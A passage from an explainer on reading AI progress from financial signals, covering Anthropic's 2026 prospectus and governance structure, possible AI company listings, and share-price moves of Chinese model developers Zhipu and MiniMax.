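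Other parts of a prospectus can be more informative about AI progress. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's main business plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI development, and that it will lose to competitors if this fails. Patents and papers rarely discuss strategy in this way. Companies are legally liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so these statements are more credible than ordinary publicity, but they describe plans and risks rather than test results.

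Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also gives reasons why its share price might not keep pace with its models' capabilities. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated public purpose. A special share gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Investors might pay less for a company that could choose to give up profits, even if its models were the best available.

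### Other listed AI developers

More AI developers may soon have share prices. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that three American companies, each worth over $1 trillion, could go public that year, and compared Anthropic with OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. But SpaceX's share price would also reflect its rocket and satellite businesses, so it would measure progress at xAI less directly than Anthropic's would measure progress at Anthropic.

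Two Chinese developers of large language models, Zhipu and MiniMax, have been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. Their share prices often move by 10% or more in a day. On 24 November, Zhipu's shares rose as much as 15% in the morning and were down about 3% by 11:17, according to *港股大模型股高开低走，智谱震幅近20%* from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体. The outlet linked the day's trading to Nvidia rehiring its chief executive and to an expansion of a Hong Kong technology index, neither of which was news about Zhipu's models.

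Three days later, Zhipu was up 19.6% and MiniMax 18.4% near the end of trading, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026). The similar gains suggest a shared cause, because a breakthrough at one company would not normally raise its competitor's share price by almost as much.

Subtracting one company's return from the other's removes most of the effect of shared causes such as interest rates and enthusiasm for AI. On 27 November, the remaining difference was only 1.2 percentage points. With several years of prices, researchers could test whether such differences predict which developer will release the better model. The subtraction would also remove any rise caused by both companies making the same progress, so it could help identify the leader but not measure how fast AI as a whole is advancing.
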